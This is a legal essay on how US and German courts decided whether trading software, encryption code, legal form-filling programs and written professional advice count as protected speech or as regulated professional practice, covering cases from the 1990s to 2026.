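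This makes protection depend heavily on the seller's advertising, since the same program might be protected if its brochure were more modest. It also assumes that customers used the program as advertised. The defendants told the trial judge that the CFTC's evidence about Recurrence's performance was flawed because it came from users who had not followed the system. If so, at least some customers were making their own decisions. And a customer who chose to trust Recurrence had exercised judgment once, in advance, much like a patient who decides to follow a doctor's orders. Still, a court can examine the advertising, whereas it is hard to prove how much thought each customer gave to each trade.

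### Code that people can read

Recurrence's customers saw only signals on a screen. Other cases were about the text of the program itself. Programmers write source code in a language that trained people can read. Software then converts it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor can execute.

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export most encryption software, which scrambles messages to keep them secret. Daniel Bernstein, an American mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code, challenged these rules. In May 1999 two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. According to the case summaries of Internet Library, one of the two, Judge Bright, agreed that source code lets programmers communicate with one another, but saw merit in the argument that it is often not expressive. Judge T. G. Nelson dissented,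 writing in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that the basic function of encryption source code is to control computers. That September the Ninth Circuit ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so it set no precedent (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999).

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The government treated posting such programs online as export unless the author took steps to keep foreign users out. It told Junger that he could send a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code abroad without a licence, but might need one for an electronic copy. The trial judge thought the code's practical function overshadowed its expression.

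In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit rejected this reasoning. Judge Martin wrote that musicians communicate through scores that few people can read, and that programmers likewise communicate through source code, so the First Amendment protects it. A court considers what the code can do at the next step, when it decides whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate it. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether national security justified the export rules, which the government had just amended.

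Film studios encrypted their DVDs, and a short program called DeCSS could remove the encryption so that people could copy the films. A 1998 copyright law banned offering the public tools designed mainly to get past such protections. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, put DeCSS on the magazine's website. The studios sued, and the trial judge ordered him to take the program down and to stop knowingly linking to sites that offered it. The Second Circuit upheld the order in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001).

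The appeals judges first agreed that code can be speech. A recipe is speech even though the cook needs an oven, and source code can inform a programmer in the same way. The law professor Orin Kerr had objected that a padlock also shows people how it works and is plainly not speech. The judges answered that code, unlike a padlock, uses a notation that people can read.

The judges then set a limit. A recipe produces nothing until a cook has understood it, decided to use it and acted, whereas a program can produce its result after a single click by someone who understands none of it. They therefore treated code as having an expressive component, which is what a person can learn by reading it, and a functional component, which is its capacity to make a computer do something. Any text that people can read and machines can execute may have both.

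The studios and the government objected to DeCSS only because it unlocked discs. The judges compared the law to a ban on trading in skeleton keys that open jail cells, even if some of the keys have slogans on them. Because the law applied regardless of any message in the code, they used intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a substantial public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The order met this standard because anyone could obtain DeCSS instantly and pass it on. But it stopped Corley from sharing the program even with people who only wanted to study it. The judges accepted this restriction because nobody had shown them how to publish the expressive part of the code without releasing the tool.

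### Judgment and effect

These cases leave two questions about any written instruction. Does a person exercise judgment between the text and the act? And is the government regulating the text because of what a reader learns from it, or because of what happens when somebody runs it?

The Second Circuit soon narrowed its answer to the first question. In Corley's case it described Recurrence as the rare kind of instruction that people carry out without thinking, and said the ruling had depended on how AVCO marketed the program. Most practical software falls between Recurrence and a recipe. A question-and-answer website that fills in an eviction form, for example, applies the rules without consulting anyone, but the tenant reads the finished form before signing it. A tenant with a deadline the next morning may not read it closely. Under Sack's approach, a court would look at how the seller told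 people to use the website, so a promise that customers need only answer the questions and file the result would weaken the seller's claim to be a publisher.

Later courts have mostly kept the distinction between expressive and functional code. In United States v. Elcom (2002), a federal judge in California upheld the 1998 copyright law against a Russian company that sold software for removing restrictions from electronic books. In Green v. U.S. Department of Justice (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington also accepted that code can be speech but treated the 1998 law as a regulation of what code does. A federal judge in Arizona rejected an attempt by CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, to use Junger's victory against a state law on sharing dealers' data.

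The distinction is harder to apply to advice. DeCSS unlocks a disc whether or not anyone understands the code, but a book or a trading newsletter has an effect only if a reader believes it and acts on it. A government that regulates such a text because of its effects on readers is usually regulating its content. Urbina therefore saw the registration of newsletter publishers as a restriction on speech. Sack could uphold the registration requirement for Recurrence only by first deciding that its signals were not protected speech.

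The judges in Corley's case also noticed that the distinction between prose and code was becoming less clear. Crude programs could already turn an English description of a program into source code, and the judges expected computers to become increasingly able to execute instructions written for people. They regarded prose instructions as clearly protected. But they had given code less protection because it works without anyone understanding it, and that reason also applies to prose that a machine executes directly, such as a chatbot's system prompt.

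## Legal self-help software, 1997 to 2022

In the 1970s, judges in Oregon, Michigan and Florida let divorce-kit sellers print general instructions but forbade them to choose a form for a customer. By the 1990s, a program on a home computer could ask a few questions, suggest a form and fill it in without its publisher ever speaking to the customer. Some lawyers thought the publisher was practising law through the program, while publishers thought they had made a form book that was easier to use.

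### Quicken Family Lawyer

The Texas Supreme Court appoints an Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee to enforce the state's ban. In 1997 the committee, then six lawyers and three other citizens, sued Parsons Technology, an Iowa company, to stop sales of its program Quicken Family Lawyer. According to Casebriefsco's *Unauthorized Practice Of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, the program contained more than 100 legal forms, including leases, powers of attorney and seven kinds of will. Parsons wrote on the package that "expert attorneys" had developed and reviewed the program, and that it would interview buyers "in a logical order, tailoring documents to your situation".

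The first time anyone opened the program, a notice warned that it could not give information specific to the user's exact situation. The notice was not on the package, and after that first use it appeared only in the Help menu. After showing the notice, the program asked for a name and a state and offered to suggest documents. Users who accepted the offer answered questions about marriage, children and living trusts, and then saw the full list of forms with the most suitable ones marked.

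After choosing a form, the user answered more questions, some with a legal explanation in a box beside them. The program used the answers to fill in the blanks and add or remove whole clauses. In a residential lease, for example, one answer determined whether the tenant could sublet with the landlord's consent. Arthur Miller, a Harvard law professor, answered common questions in recordings. One edition included a notice that its estate documents were meant for estates worth less than $450,000 and that people with more might need a lawyer.

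In January 1999 Barefoot Sanders, a federal judge in Dallas, ruled for the committee. Texas law favoured it, since a state appeals court had ruled in 1992 that even the seller of a do-it-yourself will manual was practising law. According to Casebriefs, that decision relied on the strict rule that simply advising someone whether to file a form requires legal skill. Sanders did not accept Parsons's argument that practising law requires a personal relationship with a client, as New York's highest court had in effect held in Norman Dacey's case.

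The judge based his decision on the program as a whole rather than on any single feature. He thought it went beyond a book of sample forms with instructions, because it claimed to pick the right document for the buyer and then changed the document to match the buyer's answers. The promises on the package gave the forms an "air of reliability". One notice after installation did not correct that impression, since the person who read it might not be the person who later relied on the will.

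The point about clauses has some merit, because a landlord with a form book reads the subletting clause and decides whether to cross it out, while a landlord using the program may never see a clause that an earlier answer removed. But buyers of Quicken Family Lawyer saw every form and could ignore the suggestions. There was also little evidence of harm. The committee declined to say who had complained and produced nobody whom the program had hurt, according to Government Technology's *Lassoing Legal Software*. A committee member replied that Parsons was selling legal advice and had earned between $2 million and $10 million in Texas in a year.

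Sanders banned sales of the software in Texas, but within months the state legislature overrode him by exempting legal software that carries a conspicuous notice from the unauthorized-practice law. The Fifth Circuit vacated the ban and the judgment because of the new law in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc.* (1999), without deciding whether Sanders had read the old law correctly. Sanders had thought a warning could not make the software lawful, but the amendment allowed it with a prominent warning, regardless of the quality of the forms.

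### A bankruptcy "expert system"

In Chapter 7, the simplest kind of US bankruptcy, people list what they own and owe on official forms and ask a court to cancel most of their debts. They can keep some property by claiming exemptions, but they have to name the law that protects each item.

Henry Ihejirika, who was not a lawyer, ran Frankfort Digital Services, which sold access to a website called the Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine. In 2002 Jayson Reynoso paid $219 for 60 days' use and typed in his debts, income and possessions. The program generated a complete set of forms, sorted his answers among them, and claimed exemptions under section numbers he never entered. It also left out the fee and added a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that he had prepared his own bankruptcy without help. The trustee who reviewed the case noticed errors and asked him how he had prepared the papers.

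Federal law puts special duties on a "bankruptcy petition preparer", meaning someone who prepares bankruptcy papers for pay and is neither a lawyer nor a lawyer's employee. Preparers must sign the papers and disclose their fee. Frankfort argued that it had only created and owned software that customers used to prepare their own forms. The trial judge answered that websites "don't just grow out of thin air" and that the people who develop them provide the assistance. Judge Betty Fletcher agreed in the Ninth Circuit's *In re Reynoso* (2007) that Frankfort was a preparer, because its program reworded customers' answers and determined where they went on the forms.

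Fletcher also held that Frankfort had practised law without a licence under California law. She relied on the combination of its advertising and what its program did. Frankfort had advertised the program as an "expert system" that "knows the law", compared its services to those of a top bankruptcy lawyer and promised customers loopholes. The program then chose exemptions and supplied legal citations, which she called personalized counsel even though it was automated. In a footnote she declined to say whether software alone, or another kind of program, would count as practising law. The decision therefore does not cover a program that makes the same choices without such advertising.

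Frankfort's customers ran the program themselves. When someone has run such software for another person, courts have usually found unauthorized practice. In 2007 the South Carolina Supreme Court ruled against a man named Chavis who had made a will for a Ms. Weiss by filling in the blanks in a Quicken program on his home computer, even though he took no pay. But a federal judge predicted in 2004 that Utah's courts would allow a paid preparer to use packaged software that assigned exemptions automatically. The judge saw little difference between this and a debtor running similar software at home, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Maryland's *In re Peterson* (2022).

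### LegalZoom's "real helpful people"

LegalZoom began in 1999, the year of the Texas decision, and put the questionnaire on a website. Its best-known court case came from customers in Missouri, where state law lets people who pay an unlicensed person for legal work recover three times the price. Todd Janson had paid $121.95 for a will, and two other customers had paid $249 for papers to set up a company. None of them alleged that the documents were faulty, and none had believed that LegalZoom was giving them legal advice.

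In *Janson et al v. LegalZoom.com, Inc* (2011), Judge Nanette Laughrey of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri described LegalZoom's process as mostly automatic. One question about wills asked whether the customer wanted to protect the executor from liability, with an on-screen note that most people had answered yes. After an employee checked the answers, the software put them into a template written by lawyers licensed outside Missouri and deleted the parts that did not apply. Another employee corrected the page layout, printed the document and mailed it. Customers first saw the document when it arrived, and could then get a refund.

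LegalZoom also sold blank forms to download. The customers did not object to these, and Laughrey thought they were equivalent to the divorce kits that Missouri's highest court had allowed in 1978. But she thought a jury could find that the document service was unauthorized practice. Buyers of a kit have to choose the provisions that fit and get them right themselves, she reasoned, whereas LegalZoom had advertised that once customers answered a few questions, "LegalZoom takes over". Missouri's courts let estate agents fill in standard forms as a minor part of a sale if they did not charge separately for it, but customers of LegalZoom's document service were paying only to have documents prepared.

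Laughrey objected to the work done by the people behind the website, not to its use of the internet. Employees checked customers' answers and corrected errors, which the Florida Supreme Court had forbidden Marilyn Brumbaugh to do in the 1970s. An employee had also written the program using Missouri law. In Laughrey's view, this differed little from a Missouri lawyer asking a client questions and preparing a document from the answers.

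The reliance on employees is the weaker part of this reasoning. Hadfield (2011), in *Gillian Hadfield on Evidence-based Regulation for Law*, pointed out that the employees looked for misspellings and inconsistencies, not for wrong answers or the wrong choice of form. Like the corrections that Brumbaugh could not make, this proofreading took no legal judgment, and stopping it would have let more errors through. The argument about programmers matters more, because every program has them. But someone who writes "leave out paragraph 4 if you have no children" in a form book also applies the law in advance. Adams Drafting's *LegalZoom and the Slippery Slope of Unauthorized-Practice-of-Law Analysis* likewise found the judge's distinction between the service and a kit unpersuasive.

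LegalZoom also argued that the ban violated its freedom of speech. Laughrey answered that Missouri was regulating the preparation of documents for customers, not what LegalZoom published. She dismissed only the claims about patent and trademark applications, because federal law governs who may prepare those. The parties settled the rest of the case before it reached a jury, and the court approved the settlement in 2012.

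### Settlements, a statute and a traffic-ticket app

Two southern states allowed LegalZoom's questionnaires subject to conditions. In South Carolina, the company and a customer who had sued it agreed that its business was not the practice of law, and the state supreme court adopted that conclusion in March 2014. LegalZoom promised to have a South Carolina lawyer review and approve its forms and to make certain disclosures to customers.

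The North Carolina State Bar told LegalZoom to stop, and LegalZoom sued. In October 2015 the two sides agreed that the definition of law practice did not cover a website that generates a document from a customer's answers. The agreement required LegalZoom to let customers see a document before buying it, have a North Carolina lawyer review its templates, and make disclosures. In 2016 the legislature extended a similar exemption to every provider. Under the statute, providers must also register with the state bar, which may not refuse to register them. They may not disclaim liability or limit the damages a customer can recover.

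Texas relies on a warning, while North Carolina requires a lawyer to review the template beforehand and preserves the customer's right to sue. A badly drafted will could satisfy the Texas conditions. North Carolina's review would probably catch bad clauses, but it doesn't cover the customer's choices. Fortune's *Can software practice law* (2011) noted that California and Arizona let nonlawyers prepare legal documents in specified circumstances.

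In Florida, a service called TIKD let drivers upload a photograph of a traffic ticket and pay a fixed price, usually less than the fine. It passed the ticket to a lawyer, whom it paid a flat fee, and covered the fine if the lawyer lost. In Florida Bar v. TIKD Services (2021), the state supreme court held by four votes to three that TIKD was practising law without a licence, even though licensed lawyers did the legal work. The majority reasoned that drivers dealt with and relied on a company that had no legal training and was not bound by lawyers' ethical rules. The dissenters thought TIKD only handled payment and left the law to lawyers. TIKD's software gave drivers no legal advice, so the case depended on who was selling the service.

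### Work that a machine can do

David Lola, a lawyer licensed in California, reviewed documents in North Carolina for the law firm Skadden, Arps at $25 an hour. He worked 45 to 55 hours a week and sued for overtime pay, which federal law does not guarantee to lawyers who are practising law. Lola said he only looked for listed search terms, sorted documents into categories others had chosen, and blacked out passages according to fixed instructions.

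In Lola v. Skadden (2015), the Second Circuit reversed the dismissal of Lola's claim. It held that practising law in North Carolina requires "at least a modicum of independent legal judgment" and that, fairly read, Lola's complaint described work that a machine could have done. Both sides had agreed at the hearing that a person who does only what a machine could do is not practising law.

The Lola ruling helps software publishers, since a program that only sorts answers into boxes seems to fall outside law practice by definition. But the ruling is not binding precedent, it concerned wages, and it relied on a concession. The judges had in mind a machine that could match search terms. If the rule excluded from law practice whatever a machine can do, law practice would shrink each time software improved, and a machine could never practise law however much judgment its work involved. The more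 defensible reading is that Lola's task fell outside law practice because it required no legal judgment, whoever or whatever did it.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled in September 2021 that the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer could offer Smartlaw, an online contract generator that asked customers questions and assembled a contract from stored clauses. German law defines a legal service as work on another person's specific affairs that requires a legal examination of the individual case. The Hamburg bar had sued over Smartlaw, and a trial court in Cologne banned it in 2019. An appeals court lifted the ban in 2020, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld that decision.

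The judges compared Smartlaw to a form book. Its publisher had written the clauses beforehand for typical situations and was not working on any particular customer's affairs. The program ignored circumstances outside those situations, and customers did not expect anyone to examine their individual case.

Smartlaw and LegalZoom's will service worked in much the same way. The German judges emphasized that the publisher did its legal thinking before any customer arrived. Laughrey focused on what happened to a particular customer's answers afterwards. LegalZoom's employees also handled each order, and its advertisements encouraged customers to leave the matter to the company. But Laughrey's comparison between a programmer and a lawyer with a client would apply to Smartlaw too, and the German judges' reasoning is incompatible with it.

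### Free bankruptcy forms in Maryland

The fullest American examination of a legal program concerned Upsolve, a New York nonprofit that put free Chapter 7 bankruptcy software online in 2018. By August 2021 it had helped more than 7,000 people file. Renee Peterson and Kimya Crawford used the software in Maryland in 2019, without lawyers. They owned property worth $7,520 and $3,703 respectively, and both had their debts cancelled. But each had also filed a statement about Upsolve's legal status that she was unlikely to have worked out alone, and the judges ordered Upsolve to explain what it did.

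Upsolve had tried hard to avoid giving legal advice. It turned away people who owned a home, had filed for bankruptcy in the past eight years or might have a personal injury claim. Users had to tick boxes to confirm that Upsolve was not their lawyer. They could change anything on the forms. A staff lawyer spent about five minutes checking each set of forms for completeness and consistency and did not question the user's choices. According to Upsolve, 96% of its users say they could not otherwise have afforded to file.

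The judge ruled on the program part by part in June 2022. He or she found that Upsolve, unlike Frankfort, was not a petition preparer, because its users paid nothing. Copying users' answers into official forms, importing debts from a credit report and searching court records for earlier bankruptcies were all clerical work. Publishing general articles was lawful. The staff lawyer's check was also acceptable, because it was brief and Upsolve, unlike LegalZoom, used the court's own forms.

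Four features of the program were unauthorized practice of law. It offered Maryland residents only Maryland's exemptions, and it matched each possession to a "default" exemption, which the user could edit. It told car owners to use the trade-in price from a particular guide or risk losing the car. It also removed the option to apply for a court fee waiver for users whose income was above the legal limit.

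The judge's main reason was that a program gives legal advice as soon as it narrows a user's options based on that user's facts. Users' ability to edit the result did not matter, because the program had already limited their choices. The judge also rejected the disclaimers, since the test in Maryland is the character of the act, not its label. The judge gave no weight to Upsolve's argument that its choice of exemptions was harmless because most of its users owned so little that a general exemption would protect everything.

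This is a strict rule, because the program was withholding an option that most of these users did not have. Maryland does not let its residents use the federal list of exemptions. But the judge showed that the exemption rules were harder to apply than Upsolve had assumed. Exemptions depend on domicile, which includes an intention to stay, and the program asked only where people had lived. A soldier posted to Maryland might be entitled to another state's exemptions. The program's advice on cars was wrong, because bankruptcy law values a car at the price a retailer would charge, not the trade-in price.

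The judge did not object to Upsolve's screening questions, although the site also used the answers to decide what people could do there. The difference may be that a person the site turns away still has every legal option and knows the program has not helped, while someone who sees a shortened menu may not know that options are missing.

An eviction website would face the same problem. Its publisher could explain the notice rule to every tenant and show them all the box for that defence. If the program counted the days and showed the box only to tenants whose landlord had given too little notice, the Maryland judge would call it legal advice. This would be more useful to a tenant who had never heard of the rule, but it could do more harm if the program miscounted the days.

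The judge called the question of whether the software as a whole was practising law "a close one" and let most of it stand. He or she gave Upsolve, which had already suspended the service for Maryland filers, time to propose changes, and did not decide its free-speech defence. The federal office that supervises bankruptcy cases had earlier concluded that Upsolve was not practising law, but the judge gave that view no weight because the office had relied on Upsolve's own account.

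### House prices without an appraiser

Licensing boards outside law made similar complaints about software. In 2006 the Arizona Board of Appraisal, which licenses property appraisers, objected that the website Zillow was conducting appraisals without a licence. Zillow used a formula to calculate its "Zestimates" from sales and property records, without anyone visiting the house. Zillow answered that an automated estimate was only a starting point, not an appraisal, and went on publishing estimates for Arizona homes. Illinois homeowners later sued on similar grounds, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that private individuals could not enforce that state's appraiser-licensing law.

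Zillow's estimate is specific to one house but still impersonal, because Zillow shows the same figure to the owner, a buyer and a neighbour and does not advise any of them what to do. Under Justice White's personal nexus test from *Lowe v. SEC*, that looks like publishing. Frankfort's program, in contrast, used Reynoso's facts to make choices for him alone.

### How courts treated each feature

Sanders's decision no longer has legal force, and Laughrey decided only that a jury could find unauthorized practice. Several of the features below mattered only in combination with others.

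| Program feature | Treated as law practice, or as evidence of it | Treated as lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Blank forms with general instructions | | Missouri (*Janson*) |
| Copying answers unchanged into official forms | | Maryland (*Peterson*) |
| Suggesting which document suits the user | Texas (*Parsons*) | Texas statute of 1999, with a conspicuous notice |
| Adding or removing clauses according to the answers | Texas (*Parsons*), Missouri (*Janson*) | Germany (Smartlaw); North and South Carolina, on conditions |
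| Rewording answers and deciding where they go | Ninth Circuit (*Reynoso*) | |
| Choosing bankruptcy exemptions | Ninth Circuit (*Reynoso*); Maryland (*Peterson*), even if the user can edit them | Utah, as a federal judge predicted in 2004 |
| Hiding options that seem not to apply | Maryland (*Peterson*) | |
| Turning away people with complicated cases | | Maryland (*Peterson*) |
| Staff check for errors and consistency | Missouri (*Janson*) | Maryland (*Peterson*) |
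| Advertising expertise or a finished result | Texas (*Parsons*), Ninth Circuit (*Reynoso*), Missouri (*Janson*) | |
| Notice that the program is not a lawyer | No defence in Maryland (*Peterson*), or in Texas (*Parsons*) when shown only once | Sufficient under the Texas statute if conspicuous |

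## Free speech limits on licensing advice, 2013 to 2026

In 2013 the Kentucky psychology board and the Texas veterinary board each took action against a man for giving written advice. John Rosemond answered parents' questions in a newspaper column, and Ronald Hines answered emails from pet owners. Both sued under the First Amendment and won, although Hines did not win until 2024. Rosemond won because he was a publisher. Hines gave pet owners individualized advice about their own animals, so his case raised a harder question about how far a state may control professional advice that consists only of words.

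### The columnist and the veterinarian

Rosemond's column appeared in more than 200 newspapers. On 12 February 2013 the Lexington *Herald-Leader* printed his advice about a teenager he called a "highly spoiled underachiever". He recommended taking away the boy's electronics and privileges until his grades improved. A line at the end of the column called Rosemond a "family psychologist". He had a master's degree in psychology and a North Carolina licence as a "psychological associate", but no Kentucky licence.

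A former Kentucky psychologist complained. In May the board and the state's attorney general asked Rosemond to sign an agreement to stop publishing the advice column in Kentucky. Anyone who practised psychology or used the title without a licence faced up to six months in prison and a $500 fine. Rosemond refused and sued.

The federal judge Gregory VanTatenhove (2015) ruled for Rosemond in *Rosemond v. Markham*. Rosemond picked questions that raised common problems, usually did not know who had sent them, and never learned whether anyone took his advice. VanTatenhove called the question-and-answer format a literary device. He applied Justice White's personal nexus test from Lowe's case and found that Rosemond had no client. The board had admitted that it would have ignored general parenting advice, so it had acted because of the column's content. Kentucky therefore had to meet strict scrutiny,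 which requires a government to prove that its rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

The board could not do so. Its chair knew of nobody the column had harmed in about forty years, and nobody the title had misled. The board had never investigated another columnist or author, and did not know what it would do about a complaint against Dr. Phil, a television personality who gives similar advice.

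VanTatenhove also ruled that Rosemond could call himself a "family psychologist" in his newspaper column. The board's lawyer had said that there would have been no case if Rosemond had called himself a family therapist. VanTatenhove thought the state could publish a list of licensed psychologists instead, and he cited a 2012 Supreme Court ruling that protected a man who had lied about holding the Medal of Honor. The decision may not rule out title restrictions in general, because North Carolina allowed Rosemond to call himself a psychologist, and he did so in a newspaper, not to a patient. VanTatenhove added that the result might have been different if Rosemond had claimed a Kentucky licence or taken on a patient there.

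Hines came much closer to taking on patients. He had held a Texas veterinary licence since 1966 and retired from full-time practice in 2002 because of a spinal injury. According to Judge Don Willett's opinion in *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), he then started a website with articles on pet care, and readers began to email him. He eventually charged a flat fee but helped people who could not pay. He asked for photographs, laboratory results and the local vet's records. If an animal had no records, he urged the owner to have a vet examine it.

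Texas law barred vets from diagnosing or treating an animal without first examining it or visiting the place where it lived. Contact by telephone or internet was not enough. In 2013 the board reprimanded Hines, put him on probation for a year, fined him $500 and made him retake the law section of the licensing exam. Nobody had complained about his advice. He sued about two weeks after the board disciplined him.

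### The professional speech doctrine

The Fifth Circuit ruled against Hines in 2015 under the professional speech doctrine. Judges who applied this doctrine treated what professionals say to their clients as a separate category with less constitutional protection. They drew on White's opinion in Lowe's case and on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that required doctors to give certain information to women seeking abortions. The lead opinion in *Casey* described the doctor's speech as part of the practice of medicine, subject to reasonable state licensing and regulation.

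Under the doctrine, the level of First Amendment protection depended on whether the speaker had a client relationship. In the same year, Rosemond, who had no clients, received the strongest protection available, while Hines received almost none.

The Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had ordered crisis pregnancy centres to post a notice telling low-income patients that the state paid for some abortions. The state argued that it was regulating professional speech, but the majority said that speech does not lose protection merely because a professional is speaking.

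In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the rule. A state may require people to disclose factual, uncontroversial information when they advertise or sell something. It may also regulate professional conduct even if doing so incidentally affects speech. For anything else, a state that wants more freedom to regulate must produce persuasive evidence of a long tradition.

After *NIFLA*, judges had to apply the ordinary levels of scrutiny to licensing rules. Laws that restrict speech because of its content normally face strict scrutiny, and laws that restrict it for other reasons face intermediate scrutiny, the less demanding test that the 1998 copyright law passed in Eric Corley's case. Under rational-basis review, a law need only be a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim, and most economic regulation passes. Appeals courts disagree about which test applies to rules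 that regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. Willett noted that the Fourth Circuit, which covers North Carolina and four other states, still applies intermediate scrutiny to them, while the Fifth Circuit does not.

States therefore had good reason to describe advice as conduct, and the people they pursued had good reason to describe it as speech.

### Whether advice is speech or conduct

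The Fifth Circuit abandoned its 2015 reasoning in *Vizaline v. Tracy* (2020). Mississippi's surveying board had accused a company, Vizaline, of surveying without a licence. Its software turned the written boundary descriptions in property records into lines on satellite images. The court held that licensing rules are not exempt from free-speech review, and that its reasoning against Hines had not survived *NIFLA*. It told the trial judge to decide whether Mississippi was regulating speech, conduct, or conduct with an incidental effect on speech. Later that year it revived Hines's case.

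When that case returned in 2024, Willett asked what exactly had triggered the punishment. He took this test from Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010). A federal law against supporting terrorist organizations applied to people who wanted to teach such groups to use international law peacefully. The Supreme Court treated this as a restriction on speech, because these people would break the law only by communicating a message. (The government won that case anyway.)

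In one exchange, Hines told the owner of an injured bird how to make and adjust a splint, and Texas objected only to his sending the diagnosis and treatment plan. Texas also had not punished him for watching an owner's video or considering a medical report. Willett therefore concluded that Texas was regulating his speech.

Willett did not decide whether the rule was content-based, because he thought it failed even intermediate scrutiny. One of Texas's two veterinary experts described studies in which examinations had found unexpected problems in apparently healthy older dogs and cats, and five of her own patients whose problems she believed a remote consultation would have missed. The other testified that Hines had fallen below the accepted standard of care in five exchanges, but admitted that nobody knew whether any animal had suffered. Her search of the published research had found no reports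 of substandard remote veterinary care. Willett held that a state cannot prove real harm by pointing to risks that, on the evidence, had never materialized.

He also thought the rule was poorly suited to its purpose. A vet could satisfy it by visiting the premises without seeing the animal, and Texas let doctors treat babies remotely without a prior examination. The state had not explained why it could not instead require the owner's informed consent, or require an examination only when one was reasonably needed.

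This is a high standard of proof. Willett wrote that a missed diagnosis does not actively harm an animal. But a reassuring email can lead an owner to put off a visit that the animal needs, and if the animal dies, nobody may ever connect the death to the email. A state that has banned a practice will also have few injuries from it. In Hines's case, though, Texas had nearly twenty years of emails to investigate and could not name one animal that his advice had hurt.

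Hines was also a qualified vet. He objected to a rule about how vets must practise, so Willett did not have to decide whether Texas could stop an unqualified person from sending the same emails.

Lauren Richwine is a "death doula" who helps dying people and their families plan funerals. She had no licence to provide funeral services, which Indiana defined to include counselling people about what to do with human remains. After someone in the funeral industry complained, the state's funeral board ordered her to stop discussing burial and cremation options, going through funeral homes' price lists with families, and helping them choose music and readings.

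In *Lauren Richwine v. Kathleen Matuszak*, Judge Ilana Rovner (2025) wrote for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Indiana, Illinois and Wisconsin. She upheld a preliminary injunction that let Richwine keep advising families during her lawsuit. Like Willett, she found that the state would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. No customer had complained, and Richwine told her clients that they had to hire a licensed funeral director. Indiana also let other unlicensed people conduct memorial services. Rovner did not see how public health depended on who helped a family choose a poem. She thought Richwine might protect consumers because, unlike a funeral home, she does not profit from what a family buys.

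The injunction did not cover physical work. Richwine had once helped wrap and dress a body, and she did not argue that this was speech. According to the Institute for Justice (2026), whose lawyers represented her, the case ended in her favour on 11 June 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge makes binding. Indiana Public Media's *Fort Wayne death doula wins challenge to state restrictions* (2026) reported that the decree made the injunction permanent.

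Two other appeals courts have sided with the states. Heather Del Castillo gave clients in Florida individualized diet advice without a dietitian's licence. In Del Castillo v. Secretary, Florida Department of Health (2022), the Eleventh Circuit held that Florida was regulating an occupation and that any burden on her speech was incidental, so the state did not have to prove that unlicensed diet coaches had hurt anyone. In 360 Virtual Drone Services v. Ritter (2024), the Fourth Circuit upheld a North Carolina rule that stopped an unlicensed drone operator from selling maps and models of land. The court treated the rule as a regulation of conduct and found that it passed intermediate scrutiny.

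A measured map, which a buyer may rely on to fix a boundary, is arguably more like a technical product than advice, but that does not explain the result in Del Castillo's case. She talked to clients about what they should eat, and it is hard to see why that is conduct if Richwine's conversations about cremation are speech. Rovner acknowledged that judges around the country have not drawn the line consistently.

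| Case | What the person did | How the judges classified the rule | What the state had to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rosemond* (2015) | Answered readers' questions in a newspaper | Content-based restriction on speech | A compelling interest, real harm and a narrowly tailored rule | State lost |
| *Del Castillo* (2022) | Gave individualized diet advice | Regulation of conduct | No harm from such advice | State won |
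| *360 Virtual Drone* (2024) | Sold maps and models of land | Regulation of conduct | A substantial interest and a rule suitably drawn to protect it | State won |
| *Hines* (2024) | Diagnosed animals by email | Restriction on speech | Real harm, and a rule that directly reduced it without excessive limits on speech | State lost |
| *Richwine* (2025) | Advised families on funerals | Restriction on speech | The same as in *Hines* | State probably could not |

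Texas asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling for Hines. His lawyers argued in their *Brief in Response* (2025) that the appeals courts disagreed about how to tell a regulation of speech from a regulation of conduct that incidentally affects speech. Texas's supporters complained in an *Amici Brief* (2025) that people were using challenges to particular applications of a licensing law to flout the whole system. They have a point, because the people who bring these cases tend to be careful and have clean records, while states pass licensing laws mainly because of people who don't fit that description. But Willett and Rovner each left the licensing law in place and only stopped officials from applying it to one person's conversations.

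### Volunteers and a debt form in New York

Upsolve, the nonprofit whose bankruptcy software a Maryland judge examined in 2022, also wanted to help New Yorkers sued by debt collectors. New York has a standard form for answering these lawsuits. According to the Institute for Justice (2026), which also represents Upsolve, trained volunteers help people understand the form, including defences such as the time limit on old debts, and decide whether and how to respond. The volunteers disclose that they are not lawyers. John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, was to be one of the volunteers.

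Law360's *Non-Atty Advice To Debtors Is Unprotected, 2nd Circ. Told* reported on a hearing in the case. A lawyer for New York agreed that someone without a licence could give a defendant a helpful pamphlet, but said the same person could not give individualized legal advice by applying legal knowledge and judgment to the facts of a particular case.

Upsolve and Udo-Okon sued before the volunteers started. In 2022 the trial judge, Paul Crotty, held that New York's rule against unauthorized practice was a content-based restriction on their speech, applied strict scrutiny, and barred the state from acting against them. The Second Circuit lifted the injunction on 9 September 2025, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Allows NY AG To Curb Nonprofit's Debtor Coaching*. The judges agreed that New York was regulating speech but considered the rule content-neutral, so only intermediate scrutiny applied.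 In their view the rule depended on the "purpose, focus, and circumstance" of legal advice, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026).

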